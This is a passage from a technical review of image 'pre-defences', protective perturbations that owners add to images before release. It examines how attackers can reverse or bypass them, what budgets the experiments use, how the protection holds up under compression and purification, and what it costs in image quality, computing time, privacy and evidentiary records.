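Liang and Pun also do not compare sharpening with earlier pre-defences on the same images, although they criticise those of Moon and colleagues and of Frosio and Kautz for needing surrogates and heavy computation. A surrogate-based method might protect images much better against transferred attacks, or sharpening might provide most of the benefit with almost no computation. Finding out would require testing both with the same attacks and an equally visible change to the image.

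## Removing the protection or attacking the original image

An attacker who knows that an owner has protected an image can try to undo the change or attack the original without having seen it. The evaluator can measure the attacker's budget ε from the protected image or from the original, and whether either attempt counts as a success depends on this choice. If the owner and the attacker each have a budget of 8/255, the attacked image can be up to 16/255 from the original under the first rule, but only 8/255 under the second.

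### Where the budget starts

Moon and colleagues use both rules, and their results seem to show that an attacker who knows more does worse. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their specially trained classifier kept 82.88% accuracy under AutoAttack when the attacker mistook the protected image for an original, and 88.54% when the attacker knew about the defence.

Extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker, who could ignore it and run the first attack. The figures for the uninformed and informed attackers are not comparable because the distance limit is measured from different images. The uninformed attacker has to stay within ε of the protected image, while the informed attacker has to stay within ε of the original, which only the defender has seen. An image outside that limit counts as a failure even if it fools the classifier.

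The classifier's accuracy on protected images without any attack was also 88.54%. Accuracy with and without the informed attack was the same in all four L-infinity tests, so no informed attack changed a correct prediction while staying within the limit. The 88.54% therefore measures how hard the limit is to meet and gives little information about robustness.

Under the L-infinity norm, one badly estimated colour value is enough to break the limit. If each value in the attacked image independently has a 99.9% chance of being within 8/255 of the original, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image will be within that limit only about 5% of the time (0.999^3072).

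A more cautious attack might do better. When the budgets are equal, the protected image is already within ε of the original, so an attacker could leave most colour values alone and change only those whose original value is fairly certain. Moon and colleagues do not report such an attack.

The L2 norm adds up the errors over the whole image, so a few bad estimates matter less. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for L2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet.

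| Images | Classifier's training | Unprotected | Protected, attacker unaware | Protected, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 71.21% | 83.56% | 79.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Preemptively robust | Not reported | 89.32% | 80.79% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 27.58% | 43.32% | 37.49% |
| ImageNet | Preemptively robust | Not reported | 43.60% | 47.54% |

In three of the four rows, the attacker who knew about the defence did better despite the stricter rule. The special training also looks less useful against this attacker. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over adversarial training falls from nearly six points to 1.3.

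An attacker who ignores the limit around the original image can run the ordinary attack from the protected image. Accuracy against such an attacker is therefore at most 82.88% in the L-infinity test and at most 43.60% in the last row of the table.

That attacker can also make larger changes. Wang, Chang and colleagues kept their defence at 8/255 and varied the budget of a PGD attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, WideResNet-94-16. They measured the attack budget from the image under attack.

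| Attacker's budget | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 92.8% |
| 8/255 | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| 16/255 | 38.0% | 60.3% |

Protection helped at every budget, and most at the largest. But an attacker who doubles the budget to 16/255 brings accuracy on protected images well below the 77.1% for unprotected images at 8/255. This is expected, because every image within 8/255 of the original is also within 16/255 of the protected version. The attacker doesn't need to know the original image, or even that the image is protected.

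The drawback for the attacker is that the change is more visible, up to 24/255 from the original in the worst case. This matters most if the photographer will see the result.

### Estimating the original

Moon and colleagues consider an informed attacker who knows every setting of the protective search and reverses it to estimate the original image. Starting from the protected image, the attacker uses PGD to find a nearby attacked image, as the defender did. The attacker then changes the estimate to raise the loss at that attacked image, which the defender had tried to lower, while keeping the estimate within δ of the protected image. After 100 rounds, the attacker runs PGD or AutoAttack on the estimate.

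Because the estimate may be slightly wrong, the attacker can use a budget smaller than ε. Moon and colleagues tried budgets of a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of ε, and reported the lowest accuracy of the four.

The number line with a boundary at 0 shows why this can work. Suppose the original is 3 and the defender's search moves it by 2, to 5. The backward search moves it back by 2, to 3. An attacker with a budget of 4 can then move it to −1, which is in the wrong class.

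The defender can hinder the backward search by starting its own search at a random point near the original. Suppose it starts at 4.5 and ends at 6.5. The backward search then returns to 4.5 instead of the original. From there, an attacker with a budget of 4 can reach only 0.5, which is still in the right class. The random offset of 1.5 did not come from the classifier's gradients, so following them backwards can't remove it.

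In a real image, the offset can use up almost the whole budget. If the software draws the starting point uniformly from all images within an L2 distance of 0.5 of the original, the point will almost certainly be at least 99% of the way to the edge, because nearly all the volume of a 3,072-dimensional ball is near its surface. An attacker who recovered the starting point exactly would still have an image almost 0.5 away from the original.

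Moon and colleagues measured these distances on CIFAR-10 with that L2 budget. The estimates were good when the search started from the original itself. With random starts, about 80% of the estimates lay near the edge of the permitted distance, and most of the attacked images made from them fell outside it.

A random start helps less if the owner releases the same photograph twice. Suppose one colour value is 108 in the first copy and 95 in the second, and the attacker knows that the software changes values by at most 8. The original value must be within 8 of both, so it lies between 100 and 103. Someone who uploads a photograph to several services and protects it afresh each time would let an attacker narrow down the original in this way. Moon and colleagues tested only one copy.

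They also did not test a learned estimate of the original image. An attacker with the defender's software can protect any number of other photographs and train a network to predict the original from the protected version. The network wouldn't have access to the random offset either, but it could use information about what natural photographs usually look like, which the backward search doesn't use.

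### Protecting the image a second time

Wang, Chang and colleagues propose a simpler way to remove protection, which they call Preemptive Reversion. The attacker runs the defender's software on the protected image, sees what it changes, and subtracts that change:

x̃ = x_p − ( Def(x_p) − x_p ) = 2x_p − Def(x_p)

Here Def is the defence and x̃ is the estimate of the original.

Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original image and the defence raises it to 108. Applying the defence again raises the value by another 8, to 116. The attacker can then recover the original value by computing 2 × 108 − 116 = 100.

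This works only if the second run repeats the first. If the attacker uses a different source model (the surrogate that supplies the gradients), the second run might lower the value from 108 to 104. The estimate is then 2 × 108 − 104 = 112, which is further from the original than 108 was. If the model partly matches, the second run might raise the value to 112, which gives an estimate of 104 and removes half of the change.

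Wang, Chang and colleagues try to prove that the second run nearly repeats the first when the models are identical. They assume, but do not show, that a small change to the image only slightly changes what the defence does. They also treat two random perturbations as nearly equal because their probability distributions are similar, although two draws from the same distribution can differ widely. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

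The test used CIFAR-10 images and WideResNet-94-16, with a budget of 8/255 each for the defence and the attack. The attacker had full knowledge of the defence and its source model, reversed the protection, and then ran AutoAttack from the resulting images. Accuracy on images that had never been protected was 74.0%.

| Defence, two rounds | Protected | After reversal | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
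| Unadversarial method | 77.1% | 75.1% | 65% |
| Moon and colleagues' search | 80.5% | 73.6% | All |
| Wang, Chang and colleagues' method | 86.3% | 76.2% | 82% |

The method of Wang, Chang and colleagues raised accuracy 12.3 points above the unprotected level. An attacker reversing the protection removed about ten of those points with one extra run of a program that takes 0.02 seconds per image. The researchers emphasise that accuracy was still 2.2 points above the unprotected level.

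A single attack can't establish an upper bound on what attackers can do, although the paper describes this attacker as one. The attacker could also subtract a little more or less than the full second change, or attack both the protected and the reversed image and keep whichever result works. Accuracy against the best informed attacker is therefore at most 76.2%.

The result for Moon and colleagues' search is less certain, because it comes from a version that ran for two rounds instead of the usual 100. A longer search may be harder to reverse. Suppose class A occupies the numbers from 0 to 10, the original is 3, and the search runs long enough to reach the safest point, 5. A second search starting at 5 stays there, so the attacker computes 2 × 5 − 5 = 5 and does not recover the 3. Reversion works best on a defence that stops because its budget has run out, since a second run with a fresh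 budget continues in the same direction.

Wang, Chang and colleagues also set a strict test for a successful reversal. Accuracy must fall to the unprotected level, and the image must become more like the original on both SSIM, which compares local structure, and LPIPS, which compares the internal features of a neural network. The reversed images from Moon and colleagues' search fail this test because their SSIM fell from 0.966 to 0.956, where 1 means identical, although their robust accuracy dropped below the unprotected figure. Failing the test would not matter to an attacker, who only needs a vulnerable image that looks acceptable, even if it differs from the original.

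The paper also tests an attack that combines BPDA with averaging over 20 random draws. Accuracy was 87.7%, almost the same as the 88.1% under ordinary PGD. This result is weak evidence about attackers who know the defence, because BPDA and averaging bypass operations inside the system under attack, and a pre-defence adds no operations to that system.

### The source model as a secret key

An attacker needs the right source model to reverse the protection, so Wang, Chang and colleagues suggest that the defender keep the choice of model private, "like a secret key". They report that an attacker who knew only the architecture, and trained a copy on the same data, could reverse the protection only to a limited extent. Attackers without that knowledge mostly distorted the images.

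A choice among public models is a very weak key. Bunzel counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 on the RobustBench leaderboard, which is equivalent to a key of fewer than seven bits. Encryption keys usually have at least 128. The slowest source model that Wang, Chang and colleagues timed takes 0.23 seconds per image, so an attacker could try 98 such models in under half a minute. Trying a few dozen combinations of unknown settings, such as the step size, with each model would still take only minutes.

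Wang, Chang and colleagues reply that the attacker would have trouble telling which candidate was right and would need repeated access to the target system, which may limit queries. This objection is reasonable if the attacker has no copy of the target. In most of their tests, however, the attacker has one, and can use it to try an attack on each reversed image and keep any that succeeds, without identifying the source model.

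They also suggest that the defender train a private source model. Their usual source model has only 11 million parameters, so training one would take far less compute than training a large robust network, but it would still be too much for most people who want to upload a photograph. A company could train one model and put it in an app, but then anyone who installed the app, including an attacker, would have a copy of the model.

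Secrecy also conflicts with transfer. The protection works on unseen models because robust networks have similar gradients. The usual source model's gradients had a mean cosine similarity of 0.49 with those of XCiT-L12, a target with a quite different architecture. An attacker's own robust model may be similarly aligned with the target. If so, subtracting a change computed from that model would cancel much of the movement that protected the image on the target, even if the two changes otherwise differed and the image came no closer to the original.

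Wang, Chang and colleagues analyse an attacker who knows nothing about the source model, but they assume an ordinary surrogate, whose gradients barely align with those of robust networks. A sensible attacker would choose a robust surrogate. A retrained copy of the same architecture gave poor results, which suggests that partial alignment is less useful in practice than this argument implies, but the attacker in that test was trying to recover the original image.

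The secret-key claim has a more serious problem when attacks are compared at the same total perturbation budget. Reversing the protection can change each colour value by up to 8/255, and the attack that follows can change it by another 8/255. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can instead use the full 16/255 to attack the protected image directly. With PGD, this reduced accuracy to 60.3%, compared with 76.2% after full reversal and AutoAttack. Knowing the source model therefore mainly helps an attacker who wants the final image to stay close to the original, and keeping the model secret gives very little protection against one who does not.

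### Compression and purification

The protection also has to survive later changes to the image. Social networks usually compress uploads, and an attacker can compress or purify an image to try to erase the protection.

Wang, Chang and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 50 out of 100 and the diffusion purifier DiffPure. They report that both distorted the images without cancelling the protection. They argue that the protection survives because perturbations computed on a robust model follow edges and textures, which a purifier treats as part of the picture, whereas ordinary attack noise has no such structure.

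They add a mathematical argument that purifiers can't restore the original, but it is wrong. It assumes that a purifier P brings any two images closer together, so that for some κ below 1,

‖P(u) − P(v)‖ ≤ κ · ‖u − v‖

From this, they conclude that the purified image stays at least a certain distance from the original:

‖P(x_p) − x_o‖ ≥ (1 − κ) · ‖x_p − x_o‖ − ‖P(x_o) − x_o‖

Consider a purifier that turns every image into x_o. It meets the assumption with κ = 0. If the original value is 100 and the protected value is 108, the formula puts the purified value at least 8 away from the original, but it is exactly 100. The assumption supports the opposite kind of statement, an upper limit on the remaining distance:

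‖P(x_p) − x_o‖ ≤ κ · ‖x_p − x_o‖ + ‖P(x_o) − x_o‖

A purifier that changes clean images very little and strongly pulls similar images together would therefore remove most of the protection. Whether real purifiers do this needs to be tested, and Wang, Chang and colleagues tried one purifier at one noise level.

Another of their tests gives indirect evidence that some protection survives. They placed DiffPure in front of WideResNet-94-16 to purify images after the attack. Accuracy was 76.5% for unprotected images and 89.2% for protected ones. If DiffPure had removed the protection but not the attack, the two figures would probably have been much closer.

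Liang and Pun compressed sharpened images at quality 40 or 70 and computed attacks from the compressed versions. They report that sharpening still gave stable gains in robustness.

This is plausible because JPEG splits an image into patterns of coarser and finer detail and rounds the strength of each to a multiple of some step. If the step is 10, a faint pattern with a strength of 4 is rounded to 0 and disappears. If sharpening first doubles its strength to 8, rounding raises it to 10 and the pattern survives. Compression can therefore increase the difference that sharpening makes.

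Sharpening is probably the easiest of these defences to undo deliberately. The filter multiplies each pattern of detail by a fixed factor. At a sharpening strength of 0.25, this factor ranges from 1 for areas of uniform colour to 4 for the finest vertical stripes. An attacker who divides by the same factors gets the original back, except where sharpening pushed a pixel value past pure black or white or where the file format rounded it. No factor is below 1, so the division does not magnify the rounding errors.

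This attacker needs no neural network and only has to guess the sharpening strength. The method also has no source model to keep secret. Liang and Pun did not test reversing the sharpening, and heavy compression after sharpening would make the reversal less exact.

Neither paper reports how protection holds up when someone resizes the image, which platforms also do routinely.

### An image the defender can no longer change

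The owner of a published photograph cannot respond to a new attack the way a classifier's operator can, by retraining the model or adding a purifier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that, for protective perturbations in general, the attacker controls everything that happens after release, including compression, restoration and deliberate removal.

A pre-defence has to withstand attacks invented after the owner applies it, because an attacker can store a protected photograph and wait for a better attack, a leak of the source model, or a second copy of the photograph. Publishing a newly protected version would not withdraw the old one, and it would give the attacker that second copy.

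The service's model changes too. This can help the owner if the service moves to a more robust network, since protection transfers fairly well between robust models, but it can make the protection useless if the new network was not trained to resist attacks.

Time matters much less for an intercepted upload. A man-in-the-middle attacker has to alter the photograph before it reaches the service, so an attack invented next year does not threaten a photograph uploaded today. The defender can also update the software between uploads. In this respect, as with leaked originals, a pre-defence is better suited to Moon and colleagues' interception scenario than to public photographs.

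Zhang, Chen and colleagues sort tests of protection by what happens to the image after it is protected. In the weakest tests, the image is left unchanged. The next level covers routine processing by someone unaware of the protection, and the most demanding level covers countermeasures aimed at it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues find that researchers have tested most protective perturbations mainly at the weaker levels and seldom outside controlled benchmarks. Tests of pre-defences are similarly limited. Moon and colleagues and Wang, Chang and colleagues each tested one main method of reversal, which they had designed themselves.

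### Evidence from anti-editing and anti-deepfake perturbations

Researchers have studied removal more thoroughly for perturbations that protect photographs against editing and deepfakes. These perturbations are meant to make a model fail, but after release the protected images can be handled in the same ways as images with a pre-defence.

In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) tested four anti-editing methods, including Salman and colleagues' PhotoGuard, on faces, artworks and objects, with perturbations of up to 12/255. They first used a neural network to measure how similar each protected image was to its original, before and after ordinary processing. PhotoGuard's score was 0.900 without processing, 0.890 after JPEG compression at quality 50 and 0.880 after blurring. Cropping and resizing lowered the score most, to 0.856.

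Tang and Bharati conclude that routine processing is generally not enough to defeat these protections. The scores are weak evidence for this, because they measure how similar the protected image is to the original, not whether an editing model would still fail on it. Processing also made unprotected images less similar to the original. They scored 0.975 at quality 50, so the gap due to PhotoGuard shrank from 0.100 to 0.085.

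Their tests with InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written instructions, are more informative. After one edit, unprotected images had an average similarity of 0.729 to the original, compared with 0.453 for images protected by PhotoGuard and 0.270 for AdvDM, the most disruptive method. The protection therefore spoiled the edit, changing the image well beyond what the user had asked for.

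Tang and Bharati then applied up to four edits in a row and described the falling similarity as a loss of protection. This is confusing, because these perturbations are supposed to lower the similarity. Their comparison with unprotected images given the same edits is easier to interpret. The protected images remained less similar to the original throughout, which suggests that some of the protection lasted.

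Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about anti-deepfake perturbations. They compared seven defences on eight deepfake generators and warn that JPEG compression can substantially weaken the protection. The apparent disagreement with Tang and Bharati may come from differences in measurement. Baek and colleagues test the protection directly by running the generator on the compressed image and examining the output.

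They also found that the defences that did best on a known generator had often overfitted to it. Protection typically collapses on generators with a very different architecture, and they argue that earlier studies missed this by testing on a few similar ones. Immune examples showed the same pattern when an image protected against one attack generator was attacked with another.

The findings on compression apply less well to pre-defences. An anti-editing perturbation has to push a model into an unusual response, which a small disturbance may undo. A pre-defence tries to move the image to where small disturbances don't affect the prediction. If no change within 8/255 can alter the prediction for a protected image, and processing changes every colour value by at most 3/255, the processed image can still withstand any attack of up to 5/255. Protection then weakens gradually. But strong JPEG compression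 can change some values by more than 8/255, in which case this guarantee no longer holds.

Removing the protection also does less damage to a pre-defence, because the attacker still has to fool the classifier afterwards. In the reversal test on WideResNet-94-16, the attacker removed most of the protection and then ran AutoAttack, but the classifier still labelled about three quarters of the images correctly because it was already robust.

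## What the protection costs

Protecting an image alters it and takes processing time, and any mistake the software makes about the content becomes part of the file. These drawbacks apply to every protected image, including the many that nobody will ever attack.

### How much the picture changes

The immune examples that resist unfamiliar attacks best also change the picture most. Wang and colleagues let every colour value move by up to 32 on CIFAR-10 and up to 64 on MNIST. They do not name the scale, but these limits make sense only if colour values run from 0 to 255. The limits are then 13% and 25% of the range, compared with 3% for the usual attack budget of 8/255. If every value moved as far as it could, the mean squared change on CIFAR-10 would be 16 times as large as at 8/255.

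They set these limits using the Universal Image Quality Index, which runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for an exact copy. Raising the limits improved transfer but lowered the score, so they chose limits that kept it just above 0.7 (0.705 on CIFAR-10 and 0.719 on MNIST). They still describe the changes as "quasi-imperceptible".

The definition of the index gives a sense of how large such a change is. The index compares two images one small window at a time and averages the results. If a change leaves a window's average brightness alone and is unrelated to the detail already there, the score is

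Q = 2s² / (2s² + n²)

where s is the standard deviation of the original colour values in the window, and n is the standard deviation of the change. Q is 0.7 when n is about 0.93s, which means that the change varies almost as strongly as the picture itself.

The same change also lowers the score of a smooth area far more than that of a busy one. If each value moves up or down by 8 at random, a busy window with s = 40 scores 0.98, while a smooth window with s = 4 scores 0.33. With changes of 32, the scores fall to 0.76 and 0.03. An image can therefore average 0.7 and still score very poorly in skies and plain walls.

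Wang, Chang and colleagues limit their changes to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They report that their protected images are closer to the originals, by both SSIM and LPIPS, than adversarial examples made under the same limit. They attribute this to the robust source model, which concentrates the changes on edges and textures. Moon and colleagues' search, cut to two rounds, produced images slightly closer to the originals than theirs on both measures, with an SSIM of 0.966 compared with 0.962.

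Image quality that is good enough for an adversarial example may be too low for a protected photograph. An attacker only needs viewers not to notice anything wrong, while the owner may want to print or sell the photograph.

### A test with human viewers

Wang, Chang and colleagues also showed 200 altered images to 20 people. They had protected 100 of the images with their own method and attacked the other 100 with PGD, using a budget of 8/255 for both. They showed some of these images without further changes and others after common edits. The participants picked out the images that looked worse than the original.

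| Editing | Protected images that looked worse | PGD images that looked worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Sharpening | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Higher brightness | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Higher contrast | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Compression | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| All | 6 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Judging by the totals, these seem to be counts of images, but there were 4,000 individual judgements, and the paper does not explain how many people had to object before an image was counted. If the counts are of images, the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The counts in the separate rows are too small to compare.

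The study also had no unaltered copies among the 200 images, so nobody knows how often the participants would have objected to an unaltered picture. The budget of 8/255 is the one used for CIFAR-10. If the images came from that set, they were only 32 pixels wide, and the result may not hold for a full-screen photograph.

As one would expect from the quality index, the failures occurred on images with very simple textures, such as smooth backgrounds. Sharpening made the failures easier to see. They could be a problem for sellers, who have good reason to protect their product pictures but often take them against plain white.

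The sharpening method of Liang and Pun has the opposite weakness. The filter leaves a perfectly uniform area unchanged but magnifies any noise in a nearly uniform one. Suppose one pixel is 4 steps brighter than its eight neighbours, which are all equal. At a strength of 0.25, the filter raises the pixel by 8 steps and lowers each neighbour by 1, so the difference grows from 4 steps to 13.

Liang and Pun acknowledge that the effect can be slightly noticeable, but argue that it does not harm visual quality because people use sharpening to improve pictures. They report neither a quality score nor a test with viewers. Whether sharpening helps depends on the picture, since a photographer may have wanted a soft portrait, and many phones already sharpen their images.

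### Computing time

Wang, Chang and colleagues timed three methods on an NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor made for data centres. The table gives seconds per image.

| Method | Rounds | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadversarial method, adapted to whole images | 100 | 38.36 | 55.13 |
| Moon and colleagues' search | 100 | 33.92 | 37.84 |
| Wang, Chang and colleagues' method | 2 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

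They describe their method as 28 to 1,696 times as fast as earlier ones. The larger figure compares two rounds of their method with 100 rounds of Moon and colleagues' search. The smaller figure comes from cutting that search to two rounds as well, which brought its time on CIFAR-10 to 0.56 seconds. The reduction in rounds therefore accounts for a factor of about 61, and an owner could get most of that speedup with the older method by giving up 1.7 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. The remaining factor of 28 comes mainly from replacing the 20-step attack inside each round with a single step.

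The paper describes owners protecting images on a phone or desktop computer before upload, but doesn't report how long this takes on either device. Real photographs are also much larger than the 224 by 224 ImageNet images, with a 12-megapixel picture having about 240 times as many pixels. If the time rose in proportion, the two-round method would need about a minute on the A100, and the 100-round search about two and a half hours. These estimates may be too high, because the search took only 12% longer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels. The software could also compute the change on a small copy and enlarge the change to fit the original, but the protection might not survive.

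Sharpening needs far less computation. A 3×3 filter on a 224 by 224 colour image takes about 1.4 million multiplications, while a single prediction by ResNet-50 takes about four billion. Liang and Pun give no time per image, but their claim that an ordinary processor can sharpen images in real time is credible, since even a 12-megapixel photograph would need only about 320 million multiplications.

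### Mistakes that become harder to correct

Sharpening needs no label, but a pre-defence that searches for a protective change for each image needs to be given a class to protect. Moon and colleagues use the classifier's own prediction. With their adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy on unattacked images was almost exactly the same before and after protection. On ImageNet at 4/255, it was 56.24% both times, so the classifier was wrong about more than four in ten photographs, and for those the search protected the wrong class.

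On the same number line, class A is above 0 and class B is below it. An image that belongs to class B is at 1, so the classifier wrongly assigns it to A. If the service later retrains its model and the boundary moves to 2, the new model classifies the image correctly. But if the owner's software had relied on the first prediction and moved the image by 4, to 5, the new model would still assign it to A. With the true label, the software would have moved the image to −3 instead.

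Another service whose model already has its boundary at 2 would inherit the mistake in the same way.

The separate labelling network of Wang, Chang and colleagues reduces this problem. Judging by their results for ten CIFAR-10 models, it also seems to account for most of the gain they report in accuracy without an attack. The table gives this accuracy for four of the models and the average for all ten. The label accuracies come from the 2024 version of the paper.

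| Target model | Unprotected | Moon and colleagues' search (labels 89.1% correct) | Wang, Chang and colleagues' method (labels 95.9% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.9% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 91.5% | 90.4% | 95.0% |
| ResNeSt-152 | 86.9% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 84.1% | 87.3% | 91.6% |
| Average of ten | 90.3% | 90.2% | 94.2% |

Every model's accuracy moved towards that of the labels. When 89.1% of the labels were correct, the six models that had been more accurate than that got worse, and the other four improved. With the better labels, all ten improved, but none went above 95.9%.

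If the images had perfectly encoded the better labels, every model would have scored 95.9%. The protection cut the average gap to that figure by about 70%, from 5.6 points to 1.7. The two methods also differ in other ways, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the software writes the labelling network's answer into the image. On unattacked images, a service could do at least as well by running the labelling network itself.

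### Fixing a wrong label on purpose

Someone could use the same procedure to fix a wrong label deliberately. This is an inference from how the methods work, since neither Moon and colleagues nor Wang, Chang and colleagues test it. The user would replace the predicted class with a chosen wrong class t and look for the image that minimises

max over x_a within ε of x_p of L(x_a, t)

The result would be an adversarial example that also resists attempts to correct it, such as compression or a small opposing change.

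With a single straight boundary, making an image's wrong class withstand further changes takes a larger change than an ordinary attack. If the image starts on the correct side at distance d from the boundary, an attack has to move it by more than d. Making the wrong class withstand every change within ε takes a move of more than d + ε, so a user whose budget is also ε cannot do this to an image that the classifier gets right. A budget of 32/255 would be enough to withstand changes of 8/255 whenever the original is less than 24/255 from the boundary.

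A user needs no such effort for an image that the classifier already gets wrong. Someone who finds that a moderation filter misses a forbidden picture could run the protective software with its normal settings, and the filter would then be more likely to keep missing the picture after compression or an update.

### Keeping people recognisable

A pre-defence helps recognition systems get an image right, whereas cloaking tools such as Fawkes depend on those systems getting a face wrong. The image's owner usually can't choose which systems benefit. If the protection transfers to models the owner has never seen, it may help a company that collects faces from social media as much as it helps the social network's own tagger.

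Wang, Chang and colleagues list face-recognition apps among the uses of pre-defences, but the effect on face recognition is uncertain. The main experiments used animals, vehicles, everyday objects and handwritten digits, not people's identities. Face recognisers also compare measurements of two faces instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes.

Wang and colleagues' results for the privacy tool RGAN are direct evidence of the conflict. When they protected CIFAR-10 images only against AdvGAN, RGAN also failed in 96.3% of the cases where it had worked before, so an owner could lose a privacy tool while defending against a different attack.

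Cloaking the photograph first would not reliably solve this, because the protective software has to label the cloaked picture. If the cloak fools the software's labelling model, the software will reinforce the wrong identity, as the owner wants. Otherwise, it will reinforce the right identity and may undo the cloak. The owner would have to test which happens, and the result could differ between recognition systems.

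Other people in a picture have no say in whether it is protected. A photographer who protects a street scene also decides how recognisable the passers-by are, and they cannot withdraw the copies later.

### Images that serve as records

Slight changes do no harm to a holiday photograph, but they could be a problem for medical scans, news photographs and images used as evidence, which are valuable because they record what was in front of the camera or scanner. Research on pre-defences has not tested these uses, so the problems described here are inferred from the methods.

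In medicine, how protection changes an image may matter more than how much it changes it. Small bright specks on a mammogram can be a sign of disease, and sharpening makes them more prominent whether they are tissue or noise. A method that uses a label could do more harm. If a hospital's software labels a scan as healthy and then protects it, the protection shifts the scan towards what the software's model treats as healthy. A second hospital's model is then more likely to agree, and doctors may mistake this for an independent second opinion, even though the first model's label influenced the changes to the scan.

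If a news agency signs a photograph after protecting it, the signature covers a file that differs from what the camera recorded. An editor would need a record of the change and, ideally, the original file.

Courts would probably want the original image too. If the defender discards it, as Moon and colleagues propose, nobody can show exactly what the software changed. Their search tends to emphasise visible features, so an opposing lawyer could reasonably ask whether it had altered a detail that matters to the case.

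An archive could keep the original offline and release only the protected copy. This preserves the record, but the archive has to guard the original indefinitely, since anyone who obtains it can make adversarial examples from it. Making the perturbation reversible would let the archive store only one version, but an attacker might be able to reverse it too.

### Who bears the cost of each defence

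The work owners put into protecting images can reduce the accuracy an operator loses by using a purifier, on CIFAR-10 as well as ImageNet. In tests by Wang, Chang and colleagues, putting DiffPure in front of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 lowered its accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.2%, but when the images were protected, accuracy with the purifier was 94.4%.

| Defence | Who pays | When | What it covers | What can change later |
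|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The developer, in computing time; users, in lower accuracy on clean images | Once for each version of the model | Every image sent to that model | The model, through retraining |
| Transforming or purifying images | The operator, in computing time; users, in delay and lower accuracy on clean images | Each time an image arrives | Every image sent to that service | The transformation or purifier, at any time |
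| Detection | The operator, in computing time; users whose clean images the detector rejects | Each time an image arrives | Every image sent to that service | The detector and its threshold, at any time |
| Pre-defence | The owner, in computing time and image quality; people in the picture, in privacy | Once for each image, before release | Only protected images, and mainly on models that are already robust | The software for future images, but not copies already released |
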